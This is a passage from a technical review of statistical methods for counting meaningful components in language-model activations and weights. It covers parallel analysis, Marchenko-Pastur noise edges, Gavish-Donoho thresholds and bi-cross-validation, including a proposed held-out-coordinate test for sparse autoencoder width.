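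Rank PA clearly helps with weak factors in heavy-tailed noise, though ordinary PA also worked in such noise when the factors were strong. Rank PA failed completely in the last row, where DPA usually succeeded. The sign-flip scores are odd, because flipping and shuffling should give nearly the same threshold when the noise is normal and even, as in the first row. These scores may reflect the implementation more than the method.

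Converting the data to ranks does not always make shadowing matter less, although Jha expects it to because ranks do not depend on the strength of the signal. In the earlier example with 768 coordinates and normally distributed data, the giant factor accounts for half of every column's variance, so it also largely determines the ranks. After the ranks are rescaled to variance 1, the second factor's eigenvalue would be about 0.9, still below the threshold of 1.

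Ranks also work poorly for sparse features. Suppose a feature appears in one token in a thousand and adds 50 to two coordinates whose noise has variance 1. The correlation is about 0.7 between the raw coordinates but about 0.003 between their ranks, because a huge value counts for no more than any other value near the top of its column.

### The answer depends on the coordinates

Rotating the data can change the result of parallel analysis, because the method shuffles columns and a rotation changes what the columns are. PCA itself finds the same components and eigenvalues under any rotation.

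Take two coordinates with the covariance matrix

[[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]]

and a very large number of tokens. The eigenvalues are 1.8 and 0.2. Shuffling removes the covariance of 0.8 and leaves both variances at 1, so the shuffled eigenvalues are 1 and 1. The first component passes, since 1.8 is greater than 1, and the second fails. Parallel analysis keeps one component.

Now rotate the same data by 45 degrees, so that the new coordinates lie along the principal axes. Their covariance matrix is

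[[1.8, 0], [0, 0.2]]

The eigenvalues are still 1.8 and 0.2, but the columns are already uncorrelated, so shuffling leaves the eigenvalues unchanged. The first component no longer exceeds its threshold, except by chance, so parallel analysis keeps no components.

At intermediate angles, the threshold for the first component is between 1 and 1.8. Sign flips and DPA give the same two answers because they also preserve each column's variance and discard the correlations.

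This is rarely a problem in psychology, where each column is a separate test and it makes sense to ask whether the tests are related. In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. An engineer could rotate this vector, adjust every weight matrix that uses it, and get a model with the same outputs, apart from some details of normalisation. There is therefore no obvious reason to prefer the original axes for the test. The axes are more meaningful in a layer of neurons, where a function such as ReLU acts on each coordinate separately.

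A researcher can check for this by applying a random rotation and repeating the analysis. A random rotation usually makes the column variances nearly equal, so with many tokens the threshold is close to the average eigenvalue. But if one coordinate has noisier values than the rest, parallel analysis on the original axes counts its extra variance as noise, while on the rotated axes that variance produces a component that passes the threshold. A component count is more convincing if both analyses give it.

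Rescaling every column to variance 1, as Krakauer did, has a similar effect. With a million independent tokens and 768 coordinates, the largest shuffled eigenvalue is only about 1.06, so parallel analysis is almost identical to the Kaiser rule. The correction for chance, which was large with nine models and six benchmarks, is very small here, and the number of components kept depends mainly on how the researcher scales and rotates the data.

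### A few very large coordinates

The residual stream's axes aren't entirely arbitrary in practice, because a few coordinates in trained models take very large values. Parallel analysis handles these coordinates poorly. Dobriban points out that if a factor affects only one column, shuffling that column leaves the factor's singular value unchanged, so it can't exceed the singular value from the shuffled data.

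Suppose coordinate 1 has a variance of 1,000 and is unrelated to the others. The remaining 767 have variances close to 1 and share a factor with an eigenvalue of 100. The first comparison is 1,000 against 1,000, so whether the first component passes is random. If it fails, the procedure stops and keeps nothing, although the second component would have passed with 100 against about 1. With many tokens, even a weak real correlation between coordinate 1 and the others would be enough for the first component to pass. Whether the procedure keeps the shared factor therefore depends on a coordinate that has nothing to do with that factor. With the upper-edge comparison, the shared factor always fails because its threshold is also 1,000.

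Large coordinates also affect how we interpret variance figures. *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) found that 30 principal components account for 40% to 90% of the variance in six language models with roughly 5,000 coordinates, and took this as a sign that the models use a low-dimensional subspace. If all coordinates had equal variance, 30 components of shuffled data would account for only about 0.6%. But if ten coordinates held half the variance, 30 components of shuffled data would account for at least half, even with no correlations between coordinates. The paper scaled every activation to length 1, which limits the influence of extreme tokens but does not equalize the coordinates' variances. A shuffled baseline would show how much of the 40% to 90% comes from correlations.

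### Tokens that share a context

Neighbouring tokens come from the same document and often the same sentence, so their activations are not independent samples. Shuffling the columns token by token destroys this dependence along with the correlations between columns. The shuffled data then effectively contain more independent samples than the real data, so the null model's threshold is too low.

Parallel analysis can fail badly when rows are repeated. As an extreme case, suppose a matrix contains 768 rows of pure noise, with 768 columns of variance 1, and every row is repeated 100 times. The matrix now has 76,800 rows, but the largest eigenvalue of its covariance matrix is still about 4 because the repetition adds no information. Token-by-token shuffling breaks up the copies and lowers the largest eigenvalue to about 1.21. Roughly a third of the original eigenvalues exceed that threshold,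 so parallel analysis would keep more than 250 components of pure noise.

Real tokens are not exact copies, and some of what they share is meaningful. A direction that separates French documents from English ones is a real component if there are thousands of each. But if the sample has only a few dozen documents, the quirks of a single document can produce a component that easily passes the test.

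Sampling fewer tokens from each document reduces the problem. *ICA Lens* (2026), which splits activations into statistically independent components, collected a million activations per model from random positions in Pile-10k, a set of 10,000 documents. This sample avoids long runs of neighbouring tokens but still averages 100 tokens per document. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) used every position of every sequence as a row for PCA. That is reasonable for measuring how many dimensions the activations fill, but shuffling those rows token by token would give too low a threshold.

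The researcher can also shuffle whole passages instead of single tokens. Cutting the text into passages of equal length and shuffling them within each column keeps the dependence between neighbouring tokens but breaks the link between columns. In the example with repeated rows, moving each set of 100 copies together raises the threshold to about 4, where it should be. Geneticists have used such block shuffles, and Hong and colleagues adapted sign flips to noise that is dependent within blocks. The passages have to be long enough to contain most of the dependence, and tokens from one document may remain related over thousands of positions. Moving whole documents would be safer, but the amount of evidence for each component would then depend on the number of documents rather than the number of tokens.

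## Marchenko-Pastur thresholds

If the noise has the same variance in every coordinate, the calculation behind deterministic parallel analysis reduces to a one-line formula that depends only on the noise variance and the shape of the matrix. The formula is based on a law that Vladimir Marchenko and Leonid Pastur published in 1967.

### The noise edge

Suppose an activation matrix has n rows and d columns, and every entry is independent noise with mean 0 and variance σ². With unlimited data, all d eigenvalues would equal σ². In a finite sample, chance correlations between columns raise some eigenvalues and lower others, and the spread depends on the ratio γ = d/n. As n and d grow with γ fixed, the eigenvalues fill the interval from a to b, where

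a = σ²(1 − √γ)²

b = σ²(1 + √γ)²

and their density at a point x in the interval is

√((b − x)(x − a)) / (2πγσ²x)

The upper end, b, is the noise edge. If the data matrix has fewer rows (n) than columns, the data can span at most n directions, so a fraction 1 − 1/γ of the eigenvalues is zero.

The largest eigenvalue of pure noise converges to the edge b as the matrix grows. In a finite matrix it lands slightly above or below b, and *Fluctuations of sample eigenvalues in a spiked covariance model with Haar-rotated spikes* (2026) gives the typical size of these deviations as n^(−2/3). Some researchers therefore add a small margin to b, taken from the Tracy-Widom distribution, which describes these deviations.

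### How strong a component must be

To study real components, statisticians use the spiked model, in which a few true eigenvalues are larger than the rest and all the others equal the noise variance. Take σ² = 1 and a component with true eigenvalue ℓ. Baik and Silverstein (2004), in *Eigenvalues of Large Sample Covariance Matrices of Spiked Population Models*, proved that its sample eigenvalue separates from the noise only if

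ℓ > 1 + √γ

If it does separate, the sample eigenvalue approaches

ℓ + γℓ/(ℓ − 1)

This is always larger than ℓ, because PCA finds the direction with the most variance in the sample and so picks up noise that happens to line up with the component. If ℓ is at or below the threshold, the largest sample eigenvalue goes to the noise edge, as if the component weren't there. This abrupt change is called the BBP transition after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché, who had already found it for complex-valued data in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*.

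The formulas are accurate at ordinary sizes. Baik and Silverstein simulated 2,000 samples of 1,000 coordinates, with most true eigenvalues equal to 1 and two equal to 3 and 4. The upper noise edge is 2.91, and the theory predicts sample eigenvalues of 3.75 and 4.67 for those two. They observed 3.78 and 4.59. They also included a direction with a true eigenvalue of 0.1, and its sample eigenvalue fell below the noise, which can happen when γ is below 1 and ℓ is less than 1 − √γ.

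A component that passes the threshold may still point in the wrong direction. *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) gives the squared cosine of the angle between the sample direction and the true one as

(1 − γ/(ℓ − 1)²) / (1 + γ/(ℓ − 1))

This is zero at the threshold and rises towards 1 as ℓ grows. Below the threshold, the top sample direction is essentially unrelated to the true one. According to *Sparse PCA* (2024), no other test can reliably detect a component this weak if all directions are equally likely.

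### Gavish and Donoho's threshold

Gavish and Donoho (2013), in *The Optimal Hard Threshold for Singular Values is 4/sqrt(3)*, asked which components to keep in order to recover a low-rank matrix from a noisy copy with the smallest squared error. For a square n × n matrix with noise variance σ², the noise edge for singular values is 2σ√n. The best threshold is higher:

(4/√3)σ√n ≈ 2.309σ√n

The reason is that components just above the edge do more harm than good. Measure all singular values in units of σ√n. A component with true strength s, where s is above 1, appears in the data with strength s + 1/s. Dropping it costs an error of s². Keeping it costs 2 + 3/s², because its size is inflated and its directions are partly wrong. When s is barely above 1, keeping the component costs 5 and dropping it costs only 1. The two costs are equal when

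s² = 2 + 3/s²

which gives s = √3. A component of this strength appears in the data at √3 + 1/√3 = 4/√3.

Gavish and Donoho give the example of a 100 × 100 matrix containing two real components, of strengths 1.7 and 2.5. With noise, their singular values should be about 2.29 and 2.90. Both are above the noise edge at 2, but only the second is above the optimal threshold of 2.309, so that threshold drops a real, detectable component. Gavish and Donoho proved that, in the limit of large matrices, the optimal threshold never gives a higher error than keeping the true number of components. The best rank for reconstruction can therefore be lower than the number of real components. They also note that the elbow of a scree plot lies at the noise edge, so cutting there can also give a higher error than the optimal threshold.

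For other shapes, let β be the shorter side of the matrix divided by the longer one. The threshold is σ times the square root of the longer side, times

√(2(β + 1) + 8β / (β + 1 + √(β² + 14β + 1)))

If σ is unknown, we can estimate it from the median singular value. For a square matrix, the threshold is then 2.858 times that median. This estimate works only if most of the singular values are noise.

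### A million tokens or 200 contrast vectors

How much the threshold matters depends on the sample size. The first case is the running example, with 768 coordinates and a million tokens, assumed independent for now. The second is common in work on a single concept, such as honesty. A researcher takes 200 pairs of prompts that differ only in that concept and subtracts one activation in each pair from the other, which gives 200 contrast vectors, here with 4,096 coordinates. The noise has variance 1 in both cases, and every figure below the table's first row is an eigenvalue.

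| | 768 coordinates, 1,000,000 tokens | 4,096 coordinates, 200 contrast vectors |
|---|---|---|
| γ | 0.00077 | 20.5 |
| Smallest detectable true eigenvalue | 1.03 | 5.5 |
| Noise edge | 1.06 | 30.5 |
| Gavish and Donoho's threshold | 2.00 | 46.4 |

With a million tokens, a direction needs only about 3% more variance than the rest to be detectable, and variance in real activations differs far more than that between directions. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports the variance of 65,705 activations at each layer of Pythia-160M. With equal-variance noise, the first principal component would hold about 0.16% of the variance. In the trained model, it holds 93.3% after layer 4. But passing the edge doesn't show that the network learned anything, because in three untrained copies with random weights the first component still holds between 3.7% and 5.0% at every layer before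 the final normalization. That is more than 20 times the noise figure, probably in part because common words recur many times in any text.

Gavish and Donoho's threshold is much stricter here, at 2.00, because it minimizes reconstruction error, which matters less to interpretability. Keeping a component with a true eigenvalue of 1.5 would make the reconstruction worse, because each token's code contains twice as much noise variance as signal variance. But the component's estimated direction is almost exact, with a squared cosine of 0.995, so a researcher who only wants the direction could still use it.

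With 200 contrast vectors, the noise's total variance of 4,096 is spread over only 200 directions, so the nonzero eigenvalues average about 20, and the largest is about 30.5 even if the vectors have nothing in common. A first eigenvalue of 25 is therefore no evidence of a shared direction, even though it is far above the noise variance of 1. A real component with a true eigenvalue of 10 would appear at 32.8, just above the Marchenko-Pastur threshold of 30.5, but its estimated direction would be about 61 degrees from the true one. Gavish and Donoho's threshold corresponds to a true eigenvalue of about 25, where the angle is still about 44 degrees. A researcher who needs an accurate direction should therefore collect more pairs, even if the component passes both thresholds.

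### Estimating the noise in weight matrices

Researchers also apply these thresholds to weights. Weight matrices usually start out as independent random numbers, so before training they follow the Marchenko-Pastur law closely. After training, researchers treat a matrix as the sum of a learned part and leftover noise, and count the singular values above the edge as learned. (This can't count more components than the matrix's rank, although some newer weight decompositions use more.)

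Training changes the size of the weights, so the researcher has to estimate the noise variance from the trained matrix. *Evaluating Singular Value Thresholds for DNN Weight Matrices* (Nishikawa, Shimizu and Hashiguchi, 2025) compares two ways to do this in small image classifiers. Gaussian broadening smooths the histogram of singular values and fits the Marchenko-Pastur curve to it. Bulk eigenvalue matching finds the variance at which the middle of the spectrum best matches the Marchenko-Pastur law. The paper uses a Tracy-Widom margin to avoid counting stray noise values.

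The methods mostly agreed. In the first layer of one network, which has 1,024 singular values, matching kept 51 and broadening kept 47 after training on handwritten digits. After training on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs, they kept 226 and 260. Truncating every layer of another network, LeNet, gave an accuracy of 76.3% with either method. However, Nishikawa and colleagues deliberately chose network types in which earlier tests had rejected heavy-tailed spectra, which have a long tail of large values and no clear boundary. Larger networks often have such spectra.

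*Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* (Dewage, Pensky and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler estimate for the query, key, value and output weight matrices in the attention layers of 11 language models. The estimate is the median squared singular value divided by 1 plus the ratio of the matrix's longer side to its shorter side. For a square matrix, the usual edge formula then puts the threshold at twice the median squared singular value.

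A threshold of twice this median is much too low, since Gavish and Donoho's constants put the edge of a random square matrix at about 6.1 times the median. The lower threshold would let through about 31% of the singular values of pure noise, or roughly 1,290 out of 4,096. Dewage and colleagues counted an average of 1,519 outliers in the query matrices of LLaMA-2-7B and 1,392 in the value matrices, so an untrained matrix would probably have produced most of that number too.

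A separate study of Llama 3 supports this reading. Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, fitted the Marchenko-Pastur law using each matrix's own variance and found no significant outliers in the tenth layer's output matrix in the 8-billion-parameter model. Dewage and colleagues counted an average of 1,490 outliers per output matrix in a Llama 3 model of the same size. The number of "learned" components in a weight matrix can therefore depend almost entirely on how the researcher estimates the noise.

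### Removing what lies below the edge

A more direct test is to set the small singular values to zero and see whether the network still works. Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2022) did this with image classifiers in *Boundary between noise and information applied to filtering neural network weight matrices*. In the first hidden layer of one network, the fitted edge was about 2, and the singular vectors stopped looking random at about 2.3. Only 14.3% of the singular values were above that point. Removing the smallest values barely affected accuracy.

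They also trained networks on data with some labels shuffled. The networks memorised the wrong labels mainly in singular values of intermediate size, so removing those values could improve accuracy on new images. With 40% of the labels shuffled, removing about 90% of the singular values improved accuracy by up to 2.5%. Shrinking the large values as well, to undo their inflation, raised the gain to as much as 6% in some networks. Networks trained for far too long showed no gain.

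Those memorised labels also show a weakness of the threshold, since a component can look like noise and still carry information. The network had learned the labels, yet the singular vectors that stored them passed a statistical test for randomness.

Berlyand, Bourdais and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning Deep Neural Networks via the Marchenko-Pastur Distribution*, tested a larger image classifier, a vision transformer with 85.11% accuracy on ImageNet. They compared three ways of setting a given share of the weights to zero, each followed by a little retraining:

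| Method | Accuracy with 50% removed | Accuracy with 70% removed |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the smallest weights | 81.67% | 67.44% |
| Remove or thin out the part below the edge | 82.57% | 71.53% |
| Remove too much, then restore the most useful weights | 83.27% | 77.94% |

Using the edge clearly works better than removing the smallest weights. But the third method, which uses the edge only to decide how much to remove from each layer, works better still, so part of what lies below the edge must be useful. Berlyand and colleagues describe direct removal as too coarse for these networks and do not claim that every direction below the edge is noise. The Marchenko-Pastur law's fit also varied a lot between layers of the same network. In one layer, it described 99.73% of the spectrum with very little error, while in another it described only 73%, with a poor fit.

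Language models seem to depend more on their small singular values. Dewage and colleagues removed a random set of singular values below their threshold from LLaMA-2-7B, as many as there were above it. The model's score fell from 0.760 to 0.710 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and from 0.458 to 0.329 on MMLU, a test of knowledge where guessing scores 0.25. In LLaMA-3-8B, removing 7,013 singular values from the value matrices alone, about a fifth of those matrices' total, reduced the MMLU score from 0.660 to 0.254. Their threshold was lower than the true Marchenko-Pastur edge, which would have classed even more of the useful components as noise.

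Removing every singular value above the threshold from another model, Mistral-7B, reduced its performance to near chance on both tests. This is weaker evidence for the threshold than it seems, because the removed values were the largest third of all the singular values in the attention layers. Dewage and colleagues say that the threshold is a proxy and does not prove that everything below it is noise.

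The smallest singular values can matter more than those in the middle. Staats and colleagues (2024) removed singular values from Pythia, a tenth of the spectrum at a time. In the matrices outside the attention layers, removing the smallest tenth hurt predictions more than removing a tenth from the middle. Many of these smallest values were below the lower edge of the Marchenko-Pastur law, like the direction with an eigenvalue of 0.1 in Baik and Silverstein's simulation. Training can apparently shrink a direction in a way that helps predictions, and a threshold that keeps only large values will treat that direction as noise.

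Staats and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, an older language model, to answer yes-or-no questions. Removing the smallest values before fine-tuning had little effect on final accuracy, but removing them afterwards reduced it sharply. They warn that compressing a model this way after alignment training might undo some of that training, although they did not test this.

### Where would the noise come from?

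The Marchenko-Pastur law assumes noise that is independent across entries and has the same variance in every coordinate. Activations have no obvious source of such noise. Apart from rounding, the same text always gives the same activations, so randomness comes only from the choice of text. A researcher can therefore use the law's upper edge to estimate how much the eigenvalues would spread because the sample is finite, but not to decide whether the directions below the edge are meaningful.

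Suppose a feature appears in one token in 10,000 and adds 10 to the activation along its direction, where the remaining variation has variance 1. The feature is unmistakable in the tokens that contain it, about 100 in a million. But it raises the variance along its direction only from 1 to 1.01, which is below the detection threshold of 1.03.

The formula for the edge is also less exact because neighbouring tokens are dependent. If a million tokens contain only as much information as 10,000 independent ones, the noise edge in the first case rises from 1.06 to 1.63.

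Weight updates are a better candidate for random noise, because each training step uses a random batch of data. *Spectral Edge Dynamics of Training Trajectories* (Xu, 2026) tested the law on weight updates from two small language models. For GPT-2, each matrix had ten rows, and each row held the change in all 124 million parameters over one of ten consecutive 200-step intervals. With so many more columns than rows, the law predicts almost identical noise eigenvalues, with a standard deviation of about 0.1% of their mean. Xu measured 26% to 50%, and reports values 229 to 576 times the prediction across the experiments.

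The optimizer, Adam, scales the step for each parameter separately, which makes the noise much stronger in some directions than in others. This is probably why the Marchenko-Pastur edge marked seven directions in GPT-2 as signal. Xu preferred to cut at the largest ratio between one singular value and the next, which gave one or two directions depending on the stage of training. Elsewhere the paper uses three, because the ratio of the third singular value to the fourth tracked the model's loss most closely, so the largest-ratio rule doesn't settle the number either. The result covers only one optimizer, but it shows that noise from a truly random source can be far from what the Marchenko-Pastur law assumes.

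Shuffling allows for unequal variances but still treats correlated noise as signal. For contrast vectors, a researcher can measure the noise by collecting a second set of 200 pairs in which the prompts differ in wording but not in the concept, and use the largest eigenvalue of those differences as the threshold. If the control pairs vary as much as the real ones in every other respect, their differences will have the same unequal and correlated noise, so the comparison doesn't depend on the Marchenko-Pastur law.

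## Bi-cross-validation

Parallel analysis and the Marchenko-Pastur edge depend on a model of the noise, whereas cross-validation tests predictions. The researcher fits each candidate model to part of the data, predicts the rest, and chooses the model with the lowest prediction error. Unlike chance patterns, real patterns should carry over to the held-out data.

### Why hiding tokens is not enough

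The obvious approach is to hide some rows of the activation matrix, which means hiding some tokens. The researcher runs PCA on the other tokens, keeps the first k directions v₁ to vₖ, and uses them to reconstruct each hidden token x. But the code for x consists of its projections onto those directions, so computing the code requires x itself. The error is

‖x‖² − (x·v₁)² − … − (x·vₖ)²

Each extra component subtracts a square from the error, so the error can only fall as components are added, whatever the true model is (Perry, 2009, *Cross-Validation for Unsupervised Learning*). The method therefore always selects the largest rank available. For 768 coordinates of pure noise with variance 1, the expected error with k components is 768 − k, so it falls from 768 with no components to 668 with 100 and to zero with all 768.

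Hiding columns alone has a similar problem. Eastment and Krzanowski (1982) tried to avoid it by combining two fits, one that ignores a hidden entry's row and one that ignores its column. Owen and Perry (2009), in *Bi-cross-validation of the SVD and the nonnegative matrix factorization*, tested this method on matrices of 50 rows and 40 columns with ten real components. The method consistently chose a rank near 20, the largest rank they tried.

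### Predicting a hidden block

Owen and Perry's own method hides rows and columns together. It extends a proposal by Gabriel from 2002, which hid one entry at a time. After reordering, the activation matrix has four blocks:

X = [[A, B], [C, D]]

A holds the hidden coordinates of the test tokens, and B holds their visible coordinates. C and D hold the same two sets of coordinates for the training tokens. The procedure is:

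1. Find Dₖ, the best approximation to D of rank k.
2. Predict A as B Dₖ⁺ C.
3. Add up the squared differences between A and the prediction.
4. Repeat with other blocks until every entry of X has been in A once, and choose the k with the lowest total error.

The symbol ⁺ stands for the pseudo-inverse, which substitutes for the inverse and exists for every matrix. The pseudo-inverse of a single number is its reciprocal, or 0 if the number is 0.

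The formula amounts to a regression. D supplies k principal components of the visible coordinates, C shows how the hidden coordinates depend on them, and B gives the test tokens' codes. The formula predicts A without using any of the values in A.

The matrix [[6, 2], [3, 1]] has rank 1 because its first row is twice its second. If we hide the 6, then B = 2, C = 3 and D = 1, and the rank-1 prediction is 2 × 1 × 3 = 6, which is exact. Hiding each of the other entries in turn also gives exact predictions, so the total error is 0 at rank 1. At rank 0 every prediction is 0, and the total error is 36 + 4 + 9 + 1 = 50. Owen and Perry proved that the prediction is exact whenever X and D both have rank k.

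With pure noise, adding a component now makes the error larger. If the noise has variance 1 and D has p rows and q columns, the expected error per entry is 1 at rank 0 and about

1 + 1/(√p + √q)²

at rank 1. When D is 500 × 500, that is only 1.0005. The difference is tiny, but a large matrix has so many entries that the average error is very stable.

The method assumes that the noise in A is unrelated to the noise in the other blocks, which is false when rows repeat. The earlier matrix had 768 rows of pure noise, each repeated 100 times. If the researcher splits its rows at random and hides half the coordinates, almost every test token has copies among the training tokens, so C contains the values that the method is supposed to predict. The error falls by about half by rank 384, although the matrix contains only noise. With language data, hiding whole documents is safer than hiding scattered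 tokens.

### The version for NMF

For NMF, the researcher fits nonnegative factors W and H to D, so that D ≈ WH. Then two more fits give the prediction:

- Keeping H fixed, find the nonnegative codes that best reproduce B.
- Keeping W fixed, find the nonnegative dictionary entries that best reproduce C.

The product of these codes and dictionary entries predicts A. A simpler version uses pseudo-inverses for both fits and allows negative numbers.

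Owen and Perry compared the simpler and nonnegative versions on 3,778 students' answers to 260 test questions. The simpler version gave 11 components, the nonnegative version gave 17, and ordinary bi-cross-validation with PCA-style components gave 14. The number of components can therefore depend on details that seem minor.

They also simulated word counts for 3,893 abstracts on three topics. Adding a small constant to every expected count raised the true rank from 3 to 4. With the rows and columns each divided into two or three groups, bi-cross-validation selected rank 3, which recovered the expected counts best. With five groups, it selected the true rank of 4, but the error in the recovered counts was about 50% higher.

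### Block size and the best rank

Hiding a larger block makes it easier to reject noise but leaves less data in which to find real components. Owen and Perry tested this on 1,000-by-1,000 matrices. Some had 50 equally strong components, and in others each component was half as strong as the one before. The signal's total squared size was equal to the noise's (high), a tenth of it (medium) or a hundredth of it (low). "Best rank" is the rank that recovers the signal with the smallest squared error, and the other columns give the average rank chosen over ten runs.

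| Components | Signal | Best rank | 200 × 200 hidden | 500 × 500 hidden | 800 × 800 hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 equal | high | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50.9 |
| 50 equal | medium | 0 | 42.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 equal | low | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| halving | high | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| halving | medium | 3 | 3.2 | 3 | 2 |
| halving | low | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Hiding half the rows and half the columns gave the lowest possible error on all 60 matrices. Owen and Perry recommend dividing the rows and the columns each into two or three groups, though smaller blocks did better in their 50 × 40 example.

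In the second row of the table, the true rank is 50, but the rank that gives the best reconstruction is 0. In the units of the previous section, each of the 50 components has a strength of √2, which is above the detection threshold of 1 but below the √3 needed to improve the reconstruction. The ranks chosen using the smallest blocks were closest to the true rank and had the worst errors.

Perry derived this higher threshold four years before Gavish and Donoho published theirs. He also simulated five components whose squared strengths were 4, 2, 1, ½ and ¼ times the threshold. The first four are strong enough to detect in a square matrix, but the error fell only for the first two components, stayed level at the third and then rose.

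Bi-cross-validation is designed to select the rank that predicts best, so it can drop a weak but real component that an interpretability researcher would want to know about.

The shape of the matrix matters as well. Perry worked out how large D should be for the method's choice to match the best rank in large matrices with equal-variance noise. If γ is the number of columns divided by the number of rows, D should contain a fraction ρ of all entries, where

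√ρ = √2 / (√g + √(g + 3))

g = ((√γ + 1/√γ)/2)²

For a square matrix, ρ is 22%, close to the 25% that remains after hiding half the rows and half the columns. For a matrix of 768 coordinates by a million tokens, ρ is only 0.15%. If D is as square as possible, the researcher would hide one coordinate at a time and fit the decomposition to the other 767 on about 1,500 tokens.

Ignoring this rule changes what the method measures. With independent tokens and noise of variance 1, a component improves the reconstruction only if its true eigenvalue is above 2. If the researcher uses the usual split, hiding half the tokens and half the coordinates, the 500,000 training tokens are enough to learn very accurately how the hidden coordinates depend on each component, so even a weak component improves the prediction. A rough calculation puts the threshold for keeping a component at about 1.08, so this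 split would keep many components that make the reconstruction worse.

### Unequal noise and parallel analysis

*Bi-cross-validation for factor analysis* (2015) adapts the method to noise whose variance differs between coordinates. For each rank, Owen and Wang estimate each coordinate's noise variance, divide the coordinate by its noise level, fit the components, and use the residuals to improve the variance estimates. They stop after three rounds because continuing can drive some of the estimates towards zero.

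The simulations used eight factors, ranging from undetectable to very strong, and included "harmful" factors, which are detectable but make the reconstruction worse. The table gives each method's worst excess error across all matrix sizes and mixtures of factors. A value of 0 means the method's error matched that of the best rank, and 1 means its error was twice as large.

| Noise variances | Parallel analysis | Bi-cross-validation |
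|---|---|---|
| equal | 1.99 | 0.29 |
| mildly unequal | 2.89 | 0.37 |
| very unequal | 3.66 | 0.62 |

With mildly unequal noise, bi-cross-validation picked the best rank in 75% of runs on the larger matrices and 28% on the smaller ones. A method designed for equal noise beat it in the first row, with a worst excess error of 0.12.

The comparison somewhat favours bi-cross-validation, because parallel analysis isn't designed to exclude harmful factors. But parallel analysis also missed useful weak factors when strong ones were present, which is the shadowing problem again. Dobriban nevertheless counts parallel analysis among the most accurate methods in this comparison. That is hard to reconcile with the worst-case figures, in which three of the other five methods did better at every noise level.

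Bi-cross-validation should also handle a single huge coordinate better than parallel analysis, which in the earlier example could stop before it reached the factor that the other coordinates shared. Bi-cross-validation compares total errors, so it would keep two components, because the second greatly improves prediction even though the first does not help.

The results on real data are less clear. Owen and Wang analyzed measurements of 15 chemical elements at 8,192 points on a meteorite, and obtained four factors with bi-cross-validation and three with parallel analysis. The four factors had visibly different spatial patterns. On gene measurements, however, the results of bi-cross-validation agreed slightly less well across tissues than those of one version of parallel analysis. Owen and Wang could not explain why, but suggested that the noise might not be normally distributed or might be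 correlated between genes. Noise in neural networks is likely to have both properties.

The minimum can also be hard to locate. On another genetic data set, with 133 samples of 44,928 measurements each, Owen and Perry found the lowest error at rank 41, but the error curve was almost flat around that rank. A researcher who gets such a curve should report a range of ranks.

### Hiding coordinates from a sparse autoencoder

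Researchers usually evaluate SAEs on tokens held out from training. This can reveal that a dictionary has memorised its training tokens. But it has the same flaw as hiding rows in PCA, because the encoder sees the whole activation before the decoder rebuilds it.

A wider dictionary can therefore score better even when the activations have no structure. Suppose the activations are pure noise in 768 coordinates, the latents point in random directions, and only the best-matching latent is active for each token. With 4,096 latents, that latent explains about 1.7% of the variance in new tokens. With 65,536 latents, it explains about 2.4%, because there are more directions to choose from.

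Varying the sparsity penalty doesn't reveal a natural stopping point either. Cunningham and colleagues found a smooth trade-off between sparsity and accuracy, with no bend, and took this as some evidence that no single sparse decomposition is the correct one.

A closer analogue of bi-cross-validation would go as follows:

1. Hide some of the layer's coordinates and train an SAE of a given width on the rest.
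2. Freeze its encoder, and use the training tokens to fit a decoder that predicts the hidden coordinates from the latents.
3. Encode new tokens from their visible coordinates alone, and measure the error on their hidden ones.
4. Repeat for other sets of coordinates and other widths.

If each SAE is trained on half the coordinates, two of them take about as much compute to train as one ordinary SAE of the same width. The test would therefore roughly double the compute needed for a sweep over widths.

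A version that reuses an SAE already trained on all the coordinates would need less compute. Its encoder is designed for complete activations, so replacing the hidden coordinates with zeros would distort the codes. The researcher would instead have to search for the sparse code that best fits each token's visible coordinates. As *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) explains, this kind of sparse coding solves a new optimisation problem for every input, whereas an SAE's encoder needs only one pass. For ten thousand test tokens, the extra compute would still be small compared with training.

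No published work seems to use such a test to choose an SAE's width, but earlier papers have used parts of it. *Fast greedy algorithms for dictionary selection with generalized sparsity constraints* (2018) hid about half the entries of synthetic data, coded each test point from the visible entries, and measured the error on all the entries. *Sparse coding for multitask and transfer learning* (2012) plotted error against dictionary size for images of digits with missing pixels.

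The closest work on language models is *fmxcoders* (Demou, Koromilas and colleagues, 2026), which trains crosscoders, sparse dictionaries shared across several layers. During training, it hides whole layers from the encoder at random and requires the decoder to reconstruct every layer. This is meant to encourage latents that span several layers, and the dictionary size stays at 16,384 in the reported results. Predicting a hidden layer is probably easier than predicting hidden coordinates within one layer, because neighbouring points in the residual stream have much in common.

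### What could go wrong

The visible coordinates must contain enough information to identify the active latents. A feature confined to one neuron can't be identified when that neuron is hidden, because the other neurons don't predict it. Even when features are spread across many neurons, hiding coordinates makes their directions harder to tell apart.

Compressed sensing, the study of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, gives a rough idea of the limits. If the directions are random and there is no noise, p visible coordinates are enough to identify about p/(2 ln(m/p)) active latents in a dictionary of m:

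| Visible coordinates | Limit with 16,384 latents | Limit with 65,536 latents |
|---|---|---|
| 768 (all) | 125 | 86 |
| 691 (a tenth hidden) | 109 | 76 |
| 384 (half hidden) | 51 | 37 |

With 80 active latents per token, hiding half the coordinates leaves too few to infer the codes for either dictionary. Hiding a tenth leaves enough for the smaller dictionary but not for the larger one. The larger dictionary could therefore score worse just because its codes are harder to infer, even if every latent matches a real feature. These numbers are only a guide, since real latents aren't random directions, but the researcher would need to check for this effect before trusting a minimum in the curve, for example by running the same test on artificial activations generated from a known dictionary of each width.

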